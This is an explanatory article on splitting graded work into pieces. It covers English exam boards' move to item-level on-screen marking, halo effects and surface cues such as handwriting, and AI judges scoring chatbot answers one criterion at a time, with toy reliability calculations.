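# Grading work in pieces and its effect on evaluators' reliance on surface cues

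## What grading in pieces means and why it could help or hurt

Fragmentation in grading means splitting a piece of work, or the judgement of it, into parts that an evaluator grades without seeing the rest. Exam boards do this when they send question 3 of several hundred scripts to one examiner and question 4 to another. AI developers do it when they score a chatbot's answer one requirement at a time. Both do this for reasons such as speed and better use of specialists. But it also changes what the evaluator can see, which may change how much the grade depends on things that shouldn't count, such as neat handwriting or a confident tone.

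In whole-script marking, one examiner reads all of a candidate's answers and adds up the marks. In item-level marking, the exam board scans the script, splits it by question and sends the parts to different examiners, so as many as ten people may mark a biology script with ten answers. Pinot de Moira (2011), in *Why Item Mark?*, a report for the English exam board AQA, points out that the on-screen examiner does not know the candidate's name, school, gender or ethnicity. The examiner can still see the candidate's handwriting.

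A chatbot asked "Is coffee good for you?", a question used in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), might reply with some paragraphs on antioxidants and alertness. An AI judge, a large language model that grades text, could read the whole reply and give it a score out of ten. It could also use a rubric, a list of criteria to check or rate, and give a separate verdict on each criterion, such as accuracy or whether the reply warns people with high blood pressure. Or a program could split the reply into short factual statements for the judge to check one by one, which researchers call claim decomposition.

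### Cues, halos and agreement for the wrong reason

A surface cue is an easily seen feature that the grade should not measure. Spelling, for example, is a surface cue when it affects the mark for ideas, but not in a spelling test. For AI judges, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists length, citations, attractive formatting and emotional tone, among others. A judge that prefers the longer of two answers shows a bias only if the longer one is no better.

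The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one judgement, on other judgements of the same person or text. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, writing that ratings of particular features take on "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". His evidence included one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. According to the 1920s manual *Procedures in employment psychology*, the judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. The correlation between intelligence and physique is a good deal higher than one would expect.

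A cue is not the same as a halo, but it can set one off. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) had 200 trainee teachers rate English texts by sixth-grade learners on nine criteria, and compared the ratings with those of two trained experts. When the experts rated the spelling higher, the trainees gave higher marks for spelling, as they should, but also for seven of the other eight criteria, including level of detail. With the other criteria held constant, the experts' ratings of "communicative effect" barely predicted the trainees' marks for it (a standardised coefficient of 0.01), while spelling did predict them (0.14).

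Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is how far a grade reflects the quality it should measure. Grades can be reliable without being valid. Suppose two examiners mark four answers and both, without admitting it to themselves, give two marks a page. Their grades will agree, but they will reflect the length of the answers rather than their quality.

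| Answer | Quality (out of 8) | Pages | Examiner 1 | Examiner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The examiners agree perfectly, so reliability is at its maximum, but their marks have zero correlation with quality. Someone who checked only the agreement would not notice the problem.

Real evaluators produce milder versions of this table. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes an older study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but still showed halo effects and leniency, a general tendency to give high marks (the opposite is severity). AI judges can also be very consistent and very wrong. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for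 each permitted answer instead of writing text. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when the team sent one set of questions again. Yet rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though some of that drop may have occurred because the rewriting made the answer less clear.

### What the evaluator stops seeing

People use "marking in parts" for several arrangements that hide quite different things.

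An evaluator who grades in pieces may lose sight of the candidate's other answers. This happens in item-level marking, and also when a single examiner marks everybody's question 1 before turning to question 2. Writers on university admissions call the latter "horizontal" scoring, as opposed to "vertical" scoring of one whole application after another. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure* recommends horizontal scoring as a way to reduce halo. But answers sometimes depend on one another. A candidate who gets a number wrong in part (a) and reasons correctly from it in part (b) deserves follow-through marks, and an examiner who sees only part (b) cannot award them. Pinot de Moira describes how AQA deals with this by clipping related questions together so that they go to the same examiner. This is harder to do when the connection between answers is less formal. A reader of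 Bertram's (2012) blog post on marking, *Evaluating students*, observed that students often explain a point painstakingly in their first essay and only briefly in the next, because they expect the professor to have just read the first. A marker who has not read it may mistake the brevity for ignorance.

In other arrangements the evaluator sees a piece without the surrounding text, such as one sentence of a translation or one claim from a chatbot's reply. A claim like "It doubled the following year" can't be checked without knowing what "it" was. One tradition in essay marking also holds that a piece of writing is more than the sum of its parts, so even careful marks for the parts do not add up to the right grade. *Assessing the assessors* found both approaches in one small group of markers, some of whom worked from a checklist and others from their impression of the whole.

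Grading one criterion at a time divides the rubric, but the judge may still see the whole text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the AI judges rate one criterion at a time by default. In the alternative, they read the whole rubric at once but still return a verdict on each criterion. A judge asked to rate only an essay's "organisation" could still be influenced by its misspellings or its two extra pages.

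*Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) offers some evidence that dividing traits among raters reduces halo. Groups of 40 raters scored the same 2,000 school essays. Four of the groups each rated a single trait (development, organisation, voice or conventions), and another group rated all four. Correlations between traits ran from .55 to .75 when one rater scored everything, and from .42 to .63 when different people scored each trait. The lower correlations suggest less halo, although some of the gap may reflect differences in severity, since a lenient rater who scores four traits raises all four together. The study also did not assign raters to groups at random. Even the single-trait scores had something in common beyond the traits themselves, and it correlated at .91 with the corresponding factor in the scores of the people who rated everything. Lai and colleagues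 called this odd and asked for research on whether other aspects of the writing affect a rater who is scoring only one. An impression of the whole essay, including its surface features, would produce this pattern, but other things might too.

Finally, an evaluator may score each answer alone (pointwise judging) or choose between two answers shown together (pairwise judging). Psychologists call this distinction separate versus joint evaluation. Some cues, such as which answer comes first, exist only in a comparison.

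These separations can be combined. An examiner who marks only question 3 still reads a complete answer and applies every criterion to it, while an AI judge that checks isolated claims may work without the full text or most of the criteria. Applying a finding about one arrangement to another therefore requires justification.

### Isolation as protection

The case for hiding information from evaluators is old. *Procedures in employment psychology* already advised judges to rate everybody on one ability, then everybody on the next, so that their general attitude to a person would influence the particular ratings less. The best-known modern version is a passage from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which Bertram quotes. As a young professor, Kahneman read each student's exam booklet from start to finish and noticed that the grades within a booklet were suspiciously alike.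 If the first essay was good, he gave the student the benefit of the doubt whenever a later statement was vague, so the first essay counted for more than the second even though they were supposed to count equally.

Kahneman then switched to grading all the answers to one question before moving to the next. This was uncomfortable because the same student's grades were now often inconsistent, and he became less confident in them. He kept the method anyway, reasoning that it "decorrelates error", so misjudging the first essay no longer leads to misjudging the second. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* applies much the same idea to hiring and corporate strategy by having evaluators rate key attributes separately before reaching an overall verdict.

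If evaluators work this way, fragmentation should weaken the effect of surface cues. A grader who gave the first answer an undeserved point for neat handwriting would no longer give the remaining nine the benefit of the doubt because of it. This is an inference from Kahneman's story, which is about the quality of an earlier essay carrying over and does not mention handwriting or length. Scattered grades are also ambiguous evidence, because they would appear whether the halo had gone or the grader had become less sure of each answer.

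Question-by-question marking doesn't end carry-over either, but it changes which answer the carry-over comes from. Bertram suspected that the previous student's answer would now influence how the next one is marked. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes how a weak essay may make the next one look better by contrast or drag its rating down. Pinot de Moira replies that item-marking systems present answers in random order, so the influence at least does not fall on the same candidate every time.

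### Isolation as loss of evidence

A more basic objection is that halos are partly accurate. A rater who gives similar scores for vocabulary and grammar may be influenced by an overall impression, or the student may be good at both. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the first case illusory halo and the second true halo, and describe how hard it is to distinguish them using the scores. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, on admission interviews, reports the argument that a sound overall impression can make specific ratings more valid, so controlling halo sometimes does more harm than good.

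One reader of Bertram's post asked why it is a bias to expect a student who did well on question 1 to do well on question 2, when nobody thinks a basketball star and an ordinary person are equally likely to make the next shot. Another replied that a bettor may take the previous shot into account but a referee may not. Each has a point, and which one applies depends on what the grade is for. The student's other answers are evidence if the grade estimates ability, but mostly not if it records the merit of this answer, except where the answer is ambiguous and the rest of the script shows what the student meant. Cosma Shalizi, commenting on the same post, added that even an ideal reasoner estimating ability would learn more from the first essay than from the second, because uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of essays. If the first essay influences a grader more than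 later ones, that doesn't by itself prove the grader is irrational.

If the hidden material did carry information, the evaluator has to grade without it, using only what remains. That includes surface cues, which may now influence the grade more.

Malaviya and colleagues report a result that fits this prediction. They had people and AI models compare pairs of chatbot answers, given either the question alone or the question with details about the person asking, such as whether they had high blood pressure. With the details, evaluators agreed with each other more often, and they justified their choices by style, tone, length and similar features 5 to 7 percentage points less often. But the details described the user, not the rest of the answer. The human evaluators who received them also had to go through them one at a time before choosing, so their procedure changed as well as their information.

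A larger worry is that the 5 to 7 points concern stated reasons, and an evaluator who talks less about style isn't necessarily less swayed by it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) compared what AI judges said about cues with how the cues affected their verdicts, and the two often didn't match. Labels about age shifted verdicts strongly, but the judges' explanations hardly ever mentioned them. Labels about ethnicity produced the opposite mismatch. One model, Qwen3-235B, mentioned them in 46% of its explanations, but its verdicts barely changed.

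### A toy calculation

Grading in pieces could therefore plausibly help or hurt, and some simple arithmetic shows what determines which. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not findings about any real evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the quality of one answer by taking a weighted average of four sources. Each source's weight is its precision (the reciprocal of its variance) divided by the total precision, so less noisy sources count for more. In this example, the evaluator's prior expectation about answers of this sort has precision 1, the content of the answer has precision 2, a surface cue such as handwriting has precision 1, and the context, meaning the impression the rest of the script makes, has precision 3.

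With the context in view the total is 7, and the cue has a weight of 1/7, or about 0.14. Take the context away and the total falls to 4, so the cue's weight rises to 1/4. The evaluator has not become any fonder of neat handwriting. Its influence has grown by three quarters simply because there is less to set against it. (The weight of the content grows in the same proportion, from 2/7 to 1/2.)

This assumes that the context is clean. It may well not be, since the same hand wrote the other nine answers. Let the impression from the context shift by *b* for every unit of the cue. The cue now acts twice, once directly and once through the context, and its total effect with the context in view is

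1/7 + 3*b*/7.

| *b* | Cue's effect with context | Cue's effect without context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Fragmentation makes the evaluator more dependent on the cue when *b* is below 0.25 and less dependent when *b* is above it. This threshold always equals the cue's weight in isolation, however precise the context is, because adding a source to an average makes the average more sensitive to handwriting only if the new source is more sensitive than the average was.

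Theory alone therefore does not determine the direction of the effect, which may differ between cues. Handwriting runs through a whole script, so *b* could be large. An impressive-looking citation in a single sentence does not change the other paragraphs, so *b* should be close to zero unless a halo effect changes how graders rate those paragraphs too. The spelling effects that Trüb and colleagues measured make it hard to believe that *b* is zero for spelling, but they are effects on finished ratings and do not show how large *b* is.

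The model also leaves out the possibility that an evaluator with a narrower job reads more carefully. If isolation raised the precision of the content from 2 to 4, the cue's weight without context would be 1/6, not much above its starting value. Pinot de Moira similarly suggests that one answer in bad handwriting tires an examiner less than a whole script in it.

### Changing the presentation and nothing else

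The calculation does point to the right test. Does the effect of the same cue change when only the presentation changes?

To test whether grading in pieces changes the effect of handwriting, an experimenter would copy one answer in a neat hand and in a messy one, then give each copy to some examiners inside a full script and to others on its own. Suppose the neat copy earns 7 and the messy copy 6 within the script, but they earn 6 and 4 alone. Grading the answer alone has then increased the handwriting effect from one mark to two. The average has also dropped from 6.5 to 5, but that is a change in severity, which is separate from the handwriting effect. If the separate answers also went to a larger pool of examiners, reliability could improve because their individual errors would cancel out, but this too would be separate from the handwriting effect.

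A fall in accuracy does not show that an evaluator is relying more on surface cues. If an evaluator in the toy model ignores handwriting, the remaining precisions add up to 6 with context and 3 without, so removing the context doubles the variance of the evaluator's error from 1/6 to 1/3. The grades get worse because the evaluator has lost evidence, but handwriting has no effect on them in either case.

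Accuracy can even rise when evaluators rely on a surface cue. Lukassen and colleagues attached an invented citation to one of two answers, and their models tended to mark down the answer with the citation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 0.41 when it was on the better one. The models relied on the citation in both cases, but in the first it made them look like better judges.

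Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts a cue changed and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same request again. They did this in more than one format, which provides a small test of grading in pieces. One format asked a single question about which answer was better, and another asked a question for each of six criteria and averaged the results. Splitting the question raised the average effect of the cues in six of the eight models, though by less than a percentage point in four of those six. It left the effect unchanged in one model and lowered it by 4.1 points in another, which was the largest change. A further format kept the single question but rearranged the same text into labelled fields. This changed the average effect by 3 points in one model, so the effects of splitting are hard to distinguish from those of layout. The models also saw both answers in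 full throughout, so the comparison tests the effect of judging each criterion separately and doesn't show what happens when a judge sees only part of the text.

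## How English exam boards moved from whole scripts to single questions

English schools traditionally sent their scripts for an exam paper straight to one examiner, who marked every candidate's answers in full, as Wheadon and Pinot de Moira explain in *Gains in marking reliability from item-level marking* (2013). Exam boards have since moved most of their marking onto screens, which lets them divide one script among many examiners. The boards justify this mainly on grounds of reliability, so researchers have mostly studied whether examiners agree more, rather than whether handwriting or length influences them less.

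### How on-screen marking works

After an exam, schools post the scripts to the board. The boards remove the spines and scan the pages on machines that can handle 4 million sheets an hour, according to *Inside the exams factory* (Dickens, Schools Week, 2025). Software then divides the scans into items (single questions or clipped groups of them). Edexcel (2010), Pearson's exam board, described how its system shows examiners candidates' responses to one selected item on a computer.

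Examiners work through these responses in batches. Tes' *How are GCSE and A-level exams marked?* (2024) describes an English language paper with five questions, where an examiner might mark 300 answers to question 1, then 300 to question 2. Each answer could come from a different student, so the examiner may read hundreds of students' work without seeing anyone's entire paper. On a biology paper with 55 short items, an examiner might mark 1,000 answers to each item. In the May and June exams of 2025, Pearson (2025) received 5.9 million scripts, and its examiners marked 108.7 million separate items online.

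Boards can also assign different questions to different markers. AQA's *Inside assessment* (2019) reports that examiners with no teaching experience are likely to mark short questions as accurately as experienced teachers, so boards began to recruit general markers for those questions. Subject specialists still mark longer answers.

The software usually assigns answers to examiners at random. This is a separate feature from splitting, since a board could also send out whole scripts at random. *Quality control of examination marking*, a Cambridge Assessment article, lists the two separately. AQA adopted them together, which makes it harder to say which of them caused any improvement.

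To hold everyone to one standard, senior examiners agree on marks for some real answers, called seeds, before marking starts. In some systems examiners must mark a few seeds correctly every time they log on, and the software also mixes seeds into their ordinary work without telling them. An examiner who strays too far from the agreed mark has to stop marking that question. *Exam marking* (2018), by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, notes that they can carry on with other questions in the meantime. A team leader then reviews the examiner's marking and gives feedback. If the examiner keeps failing, the board may bar them from the question and have someone else re-mark the answers.

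The permitted difference in marks depends on how many marks the question is worth. AQA's standard tolerances in 2019 ranged from zero on questions worth up to three marks to five on questions worth more than 30. For long essays, some boards instead use double marking, in which two examiners mark the same answer and a team leader steps in if their marks are far apart.

The older paper system gave boards much less information. Each examiner sent a sample of marked scripts to a senior colleague, who used it to judge whether to adjust all of that examiner's marks. Pinot de Moira mentions "much anecdotal evidence" that examiners did not pick the sample entirely at random.

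However, seeds don't catch every examiner who should be stopped. In *Identifying Errant Markers* (2013), Pinot de Moira simulated the checks on a 27-mark English essay. If the board checks 10% of an examiner's 500 answers, tolerates differences of up to six marks and acts after three failures, it identifies just under three quarters of the examiners it should stop. With a tolerance of two marks, it identifies practically all of them but has to stop many more people. Pinot de Moira concluded that sample checks do little to improve marks directly and mainly show the board whom to retrain.

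Checking examiners against the senior examiners' marks cannot reveal a bias that the senior examiners share. They see the same handwriting as everyone else when they set the mark for a seed. If they gave a tidy answer 8 when it deserved 7, an examiner who also gives it 8 passes the check, while one who gives it 7 moves closer to failing. Double marking has the same weakness, because the two examiners who gave two marks a page would pass it every time. Where the tolerance is two marks, even an examiner with an unusual dislike of messy writing could take a mark off every messy answer and still pass.

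### How far the change has gone

Edexcel introduced on-screen marking in 2003. By the summer of 2012, according to Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014), the boards were scanning about two thirds of all scripts for GCSEs (which students take at 16), A levels (usually at 18) and other academic exams. But examiners still marked 54% of scripts whole and only 45% by item, so roughly a fifth of scripts were shown on screen without being split into items.

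Whether a board split a script depended on its policies as well as its technology. AQA, Edexcel and the Welsh board WJEC split many of the scripts they marked on screen. OCR, Cambridge International Examinations, the International Baccalaureate and the Northern Irish board CCEA gave each script to one examiner, though OCR's software let examiners go through their scripts one question at a time, as Kahneman did.

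Splitting has since become normal, though boards still mark some papers whole. AQA's *A whistle-stop guide to setting, marking and grading exams* (2019) states that AQA splits scripts into individual questions in "the vast majority of cases". Pearson uses both methods, according to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty*, and WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* sets out one procedure for items on screen and another for traditional scripts. OCR scans most of its scripts and has examiners mark them online, but this alone doesn't show whether it splits them.

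In summer 2025, more than 1.3 million GCSE, AS and A-level students in England produced over 17 million scripts, and the boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. The latest official accounts still describe a mix of whole-script and single-question marking. Ofqual (2025) reports that examiners now mark most externally examined papers online, by item or whole depending on the type of paper. According to the government's guidance for students, *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026), boards "typically" split scripts into individual questions. Neither account gives a percentage to compare with the 45% of 2012.

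### Why errors cancel

Pinot de Moira's main argument for splitting is statistical. If every answer has a true mark, an error is any difference between that mark and the one the examiner gives. If the board has trained its examiners well, they will be too generous about as often as they are too harsh. But an examiner who is generous on question 1 will probably be generous on question 2 too, so the errors add up when one person marks the whole script. When different people mark the questions, one examiner's generosity tends to offset another's harshness.

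To see how much this matters, let *s* be the standard deviation of the error on one item, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors on any two items in a script. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances. With *n* items there are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the variance of the error in the total mark is

*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² = *ns*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

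Suppose a script has ten items and the marking error on each has a standard deviation of one mark. If one examiner marks them all and the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.3, the variance of the total error is 10 × 3.7 = 37 and its standard deviation is about 6.1 marks. If ten examiners mark one item each and their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the variance is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2 marks.

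The error in the total has almost halved, although nobody has become better at marking a question. Pinot de Moira (2013) writes in *Seeds of Doubt* that splitting scripts can make a candidate's final mark more reliable, but that the marking itself improves only through training and better questions and mark schemes. Consistent with this, Ofqual found in *Marking consistency metrics* that marking was about as consistent in 2017 as in 2013, judging by six-mark questions.

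Pinot de Moira argues that even if candidates' marks move closer together when errors cancel out, the candidates are no harder to tell apart, because any spread lost this way was only error.

Splitting helps much less when a paper has few questions. With two items and the same *s* and *r*, it lowers the standard deviation from 1.6 marks to 1.4, a fall of 12% compared with 48% for ten items. Papers with only a few essays therefore gain the least, though they often need it most. Dickens cites 2018 Ofqual research which found that about 96% of grades in maths, but only about half in English language and literature, were those a principal examiner would have given.

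*Identifying Errant Markers* tests the argument on a GCSE English paper with two essays. Examiners had marked the essays in an earlier experiment, and Pinot de Moira knew how far their marks were from a senior examiner's. Pinot de Moira simulated an error for each essay separately, added the two, and compared the totals with the errors examiners made on whole papers. The separately drawn errors produced totals closer to the senior examiner's mark. This confirms only half of the theory, although Pinot de Moira treats it as empirical confirmation of the whole. The data suggest that one examiner's errors on two essays tend to go in the same direction, but the simulation assumed that two examiners' errors would be unrelated.

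### What doesn't cancel

The assumption fails when all examiners react to the same feature of a script. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the error variance of 1 on each answer has three components: 0.2 from the examiner's general severity, 0.1 from a reaction to the candidate's handwriting that all examiners share, and 0.7 from slips that differ from answer to answer.

| Source of error | Variance per answer | Variance of total, one examiner | Variance of total, ten examiners |
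|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner's severity | 0.2 | 20 | 2 |
| Shared reaction to handwriting | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Slips on particular answers | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| All errors | 1.0 | 37 | 19 |

If one person marks all ten answers, their severity shifts every mark in the same direction and contributes 10² × 0.2 = 20 to the variance of the total mark. If ten people mark one answer each, severity contributes only 10 × 0.2 = 2. Handwriting contributes 10² × 0.1 = 10 in both cases, because the candidate's handwriting is the same on every answer.

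Splitting still makes the marks more reliable, reducing the standard deviation of the error from 6.1 marks to 4.4, though not to 3.2. But it doesn't reduce the handwriting bias. A candidate whose handwriting is one standard deviation more pleasing than average gains about three marks over the ten answers under either system, so handwriting accounts for 53% of the error variance after splitting, up from 27%.

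Differences in how much examiners mind bad handwriting cancel out, but their average reaction does not. Pinot de Moira accepts the general point and warns that boards must train examiners in a way that minimises systematic bias. The table also assumes that an examiner reacts as strongly to handwriting in one answer as in a whole script. If marking answers in isolation changes that reaction, the handwriting row would change too, and the error-cancelling argument gives no reason to expect a change in either direction.

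In *Seeds of Doubt*, Pinot de Moira studied where examiners go wrong by analysing about 53,000 marks that AQA examiners had given to seeds in 2012. The model took account of how many marks each question was worth, and 61% of the remaining variation was at the level of individual responses, not of questions or exam papers. Perhaps some answers have handwriting or a style that affects examiners differently. But ambiguous content or chance would produce the same result, and the model did not measure any surface features.

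### Two geography papers that switched and switched back

Ofqual found only a handful of empirical studies of splitting scripts for its 2014 review. The studies of splitting and on-screen reading discussed here measured how closely marks agreed. None of them varied surface cues such as handwriting, length or style.

Wheadon and Pinot de Moira's study has the advantage of using live exams. Over three years, two A-level geography papers went from whole-script marking to item-level marking and back again. The switch back is useful because steady improvement in examiner training should have made the third year the best of the three. Comparing the middle year with the years on both sides therefore offers some protection against that explanation.

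Wheadon and Pinot de Moira found "substantial gains" in reliability for the highest-performing candidates when examiners marked by item. Ofqual says more cautiously that the change "appeared to improve" reliability, particularly for those candidates. Neither the study's abstract nor Ofqual's summary gives a figure for the gain, so it is hard to compare with the near-halving in the ten-item example.

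It is unclear why the best candidates would gain most. Exam boards had told Ofqual that an examiner who marks a single school's scripts tends to spread marks over the whole available range, which lowers them at strong schools and raises them at weak ones. Item-level marking should prevent this by mixing answers from many schools, but the gains did not appear to be associated with any characteristics of a school's entry, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility, which would need checking, is that weaker scripts contain more blanks and obvious mistakes. All examiners mark these alike, so there is less marking error to cancel out.

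The result also has more than one possible explanation. Both severity and a halo effect make an examiner's errors on different questions resemble one another, which raises *r*. If splitting lowered *r* in geography, it may be because differences in severity cancelled out, because examiners no longer carried an impression from one answer to the next, or both. The candidates, questions and perhaps examiners also changed each year, as in any live exam.

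### The Edexcel pilots

Edexcel ran its own comparison when it introduced on-screen marking. In 2003, examiners marked GCSE English, GCSE maths and A-level maths papers both traditionally, as whole scripts, and online, by item. Two examiners marked each English paper and a quarter of the maths papers in each format. Edexcel repeated the comparison in 2004 with more candidates, on four GCSE English papers.

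Maths marking left little room for improvement. The examiners' average marks were identical online and differed by at most 0.4 on paper. For English, the table gives the correlations between the two examiners' total marks, as Ofqual reports them. The foundation paper is for candidates aiming at lower grades, and the higher paper is for those aiming at higher grades.

| Pilot | English paper | Traditional, whole script | Online, by item |
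|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Foundation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2003 | Higher | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 2004 | Foundation | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2004 | Higher | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Agreement was higher online in three of the four comparisons, sometimes by a lot. In the fourth, the 2003 foundation paper, it fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Error-cancelling could account for much of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it. If *V* is the variance that the two markings share and *E* is the variance of the independent error in each, the correlation between them is *V*/(*V* + *E*). On the higher paper in 2004, the rise from 0.76 to 0.92 means that *E* fell from 32% of *V* to 9%, a factor of about 3.6. Splitting shrinks *E* by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which is 3.7 for ten items with *r* at 0.3. With only five items, *r* would have to be about 0.66, which seems high.

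It cannot account for the 2003 foundation paper, where the error nearly doubles relative to *V* by the same calculation. Splitting a script should never increase the error in this way unless it makes examiners worse at marking the individual questions. That may have happened, or the online examiners may have found the new system difficult, or the result may be due to chance.

Another weakness of the 2004 figures is that the online papers came from different exams. Those papers may have been easier to mark, which could explain part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.92.

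*V* includes anything that influences both markings in the same way, whether that is quality or a surface cue such as length. A figure of 0.94 therefore indicates high reliability but doesn't show how much length influenced the marks.

### Splitting or the screen?

Unlike the traditional examiners, the online examiners in the pilots saw single items and read them on a screen. Ofqual acknowledges that it is unclear how much splitting the scripts contributed to the results.

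Separating the effect of marking on screen from the effect of splitting scripts requires a third group of examiners who mark whole scripts on screen. Suppose agreement was 0.76 for whole scripts on paper, 0.80 for whole scripts on screen and 0.92 for single items on screen. The screen would then account for 0.04 of the improvement and splitting for 0.12. In 2012 some boards already had examiners marking whole scripts on screen, but for different exams, so a comparison with AQA's or Edexcel's marks would also have reflected differences between the exams.

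Some studies looked only at the move from paper to screen. In *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira cites a 2002 study by Fowles in which chemistry examiners' marks on screen closely matched their marks on paper. Between 1997 and 2003, three other teams also reported high correlations between screen and paper marks. Pinot de Moira warns that such experiments reproduced live marking only to a limited extent.

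Essays may be harder to read on screen than chemistry answers, because the examiner often needs to go back to an earlier page to follow the argument. Researchers at Cambridge were still examining this six years after Edexcel's first pilot, when Johnson and Nádas published an article in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2009) on how the choice between screen and paper affects essay marking. Scanning could also alter handwriting as a surface cue. Faint pencil might become harder to read, or an examiner might enlarge cramped handwriting until it is no longer hard to read.

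A high correlation between marks given on screen and on paper would not rule out such an effect. Suppose that marks on paper have a standard deviation of 10, that half of the scripts are messy, and that each messy script gets two fewer marks on screen than on paper. If messiness is unrelated to the mark on paper, the two sets of marks would still correlate at more than 0.99. The average mark would fall by one, which looks like slightly stricter marking, and only a comparison of messy scripts with neat ones would show that just the messy ones had lost marks.

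The pilots and the geography study also compared different examiners, and in some cases different candidates. Black and Curcin avoided this by having the same 12 examiners mark the same scripts both whole and by item.

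## The same exam scripts marked whole and question by question

In *Literature Review on Effects on Assessment of E-marking* (2005), AQA researcher Fowles described a way to test how splitting a script affects its marks while keeping everything else the same. Examiners would mark a set of answers copied onto separate sheets, one question at a time, and then mark the same answers as whole papers. Because both versions would be on paper, marking on screen could not explain any consistent difference between the two sets of marks. Fowles suggested repeating the exercise with both versions on screen.

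Earlier trials had switched from paper to screen and from whole scripts to question-by-question marking at the same time. In a 2003 trial, AQA's examiners gave school English tests an average of 0.60 more marks out of 17 on paper than on screen, while in maths the difference was only 0.02 out of 20. Fowles thought that seeing the whole script might explain the higher English marks, but the change of medium could explain them too.

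The plan's one weakness is that all the examiners mark the separate answers first. By the time they reach the whole papers, they know the mark scheme better and may remember some of the answers. If half of them start with whole papers instead (a counterbalanced design), practice and memory should help both methods about equally.

### Twelve examiners and fifty scripts

Black and Curcin ran an experiment for Cambridge Assessment. Twelve examiners each marked the same 50 scripts twice, once as whole scripts and once question by question, for 600 markings of each kind. Six examiners marked whole scripts first, and the other six marked question by question first. Ofqual's 2014 review, *Quality of Marking*, listed the study as an internal report in preparation, and Ofqual's summary, which doesn't name the exam subject, appears to be the only public account.

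When the examiners marked whole scripts, their impression of a candidate's earlier answers seemed to affect the marks they gave to later ones. This carry-over was absent when they marked question by question. Because the same people marked the same answers both ways, this is the best evidence from exam marking that separating answers stops carry-over. But Ofqual doesn't report the size of the effect or whether handwriting or length contributed to it. Even without carry-over, an examiner marking a single answer still sees the candidate's handwriting.

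Item-level marking also seemed to eliminate the largest gaps between the grade a candidate received and the definitive grade, which the researchers treated as correct, but candidates were no more likely to get the correct grade. These findings are compatible. If 70 candidates in 100 get the right grade, 26 are one grade out and four are two grades out, a new method could bring those four to one grade out while the number of correct grades stays at 70.

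A halo effect could produce this pattern, because an examiner who forms a bad impression of a candidate makes errors that add up instead of cancelling. But extreme errors are rare, so chance could also produce it. If only three of the 1,200 markings had extreme errors, and these were equally likely under either method, all three would fall among the scripts marked whole one time in eight.

Black and Curcin also found that examiners tended to be generous or harsh on particular questions, and seldom across a whole script. This conflicts with Pinot de Moira's assumption that an examiner who is generous on one question will probably be generous on others. If other examiners behave like these 12, the gains that Wheadon and Pinot de Moira found in geography may come more from removing the halo effect than from differences in severity.

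Each examiner marked every answer under both methods, so unless Black and Curcin recombined the marks afterwards, a candidate's item-level total still came from one person. The experiment is therefore a better test of what examiners do when they can't see the other answers than of how often grades are correct when a board pools several examiners' errors, as in live item-level marking.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

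The examiners believed they applied the mark scheme more consistently when they marked by item, partly because they could remember the mark they had given a similar answer. Ofqual thought the data did not support this belief. Cronbach's alpha was 0.795 for whole-script marking and 0.752 for marking by item, which Ofqual took to suggest that whole-script marking may be slightly more consistent.

Alpha measures how far the candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Ofqual describes it as an average correlation between the two halves of a paper, over every possible way of halving it. The usual formula, for a paper with *k* questions, is

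α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the question marks / variance of the total mark).

If the marks on different questions are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If the marks rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha moves towards 1.

Alpha concerns one candidate's answers to many questions. The examiners were talking about many candidates' answers to one question, and alpha doesn't measure whether they treated those alike. If an examiner read only the first answer in each script and gave the rest of the script's answers the same mark, the marking would be terrible, but alpha would be exactly 1.

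In real exams too, the paper with the lower alpha can be the one that was marked better. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (Dhawan and Bramley, 2013) compared four pairs of OCR papers, each pairing a paper that had some long answers with one that had only short answers. In one GCSE pair, the short-answer paper had the lower alpha, 0.76 against 0.84, even though examiners' marks on it were closer to the senior examiners' marks. Candidates' totals were less spread out on that paper (a standard deviation of 6.6 marks against 9.3), which lowers alpha.

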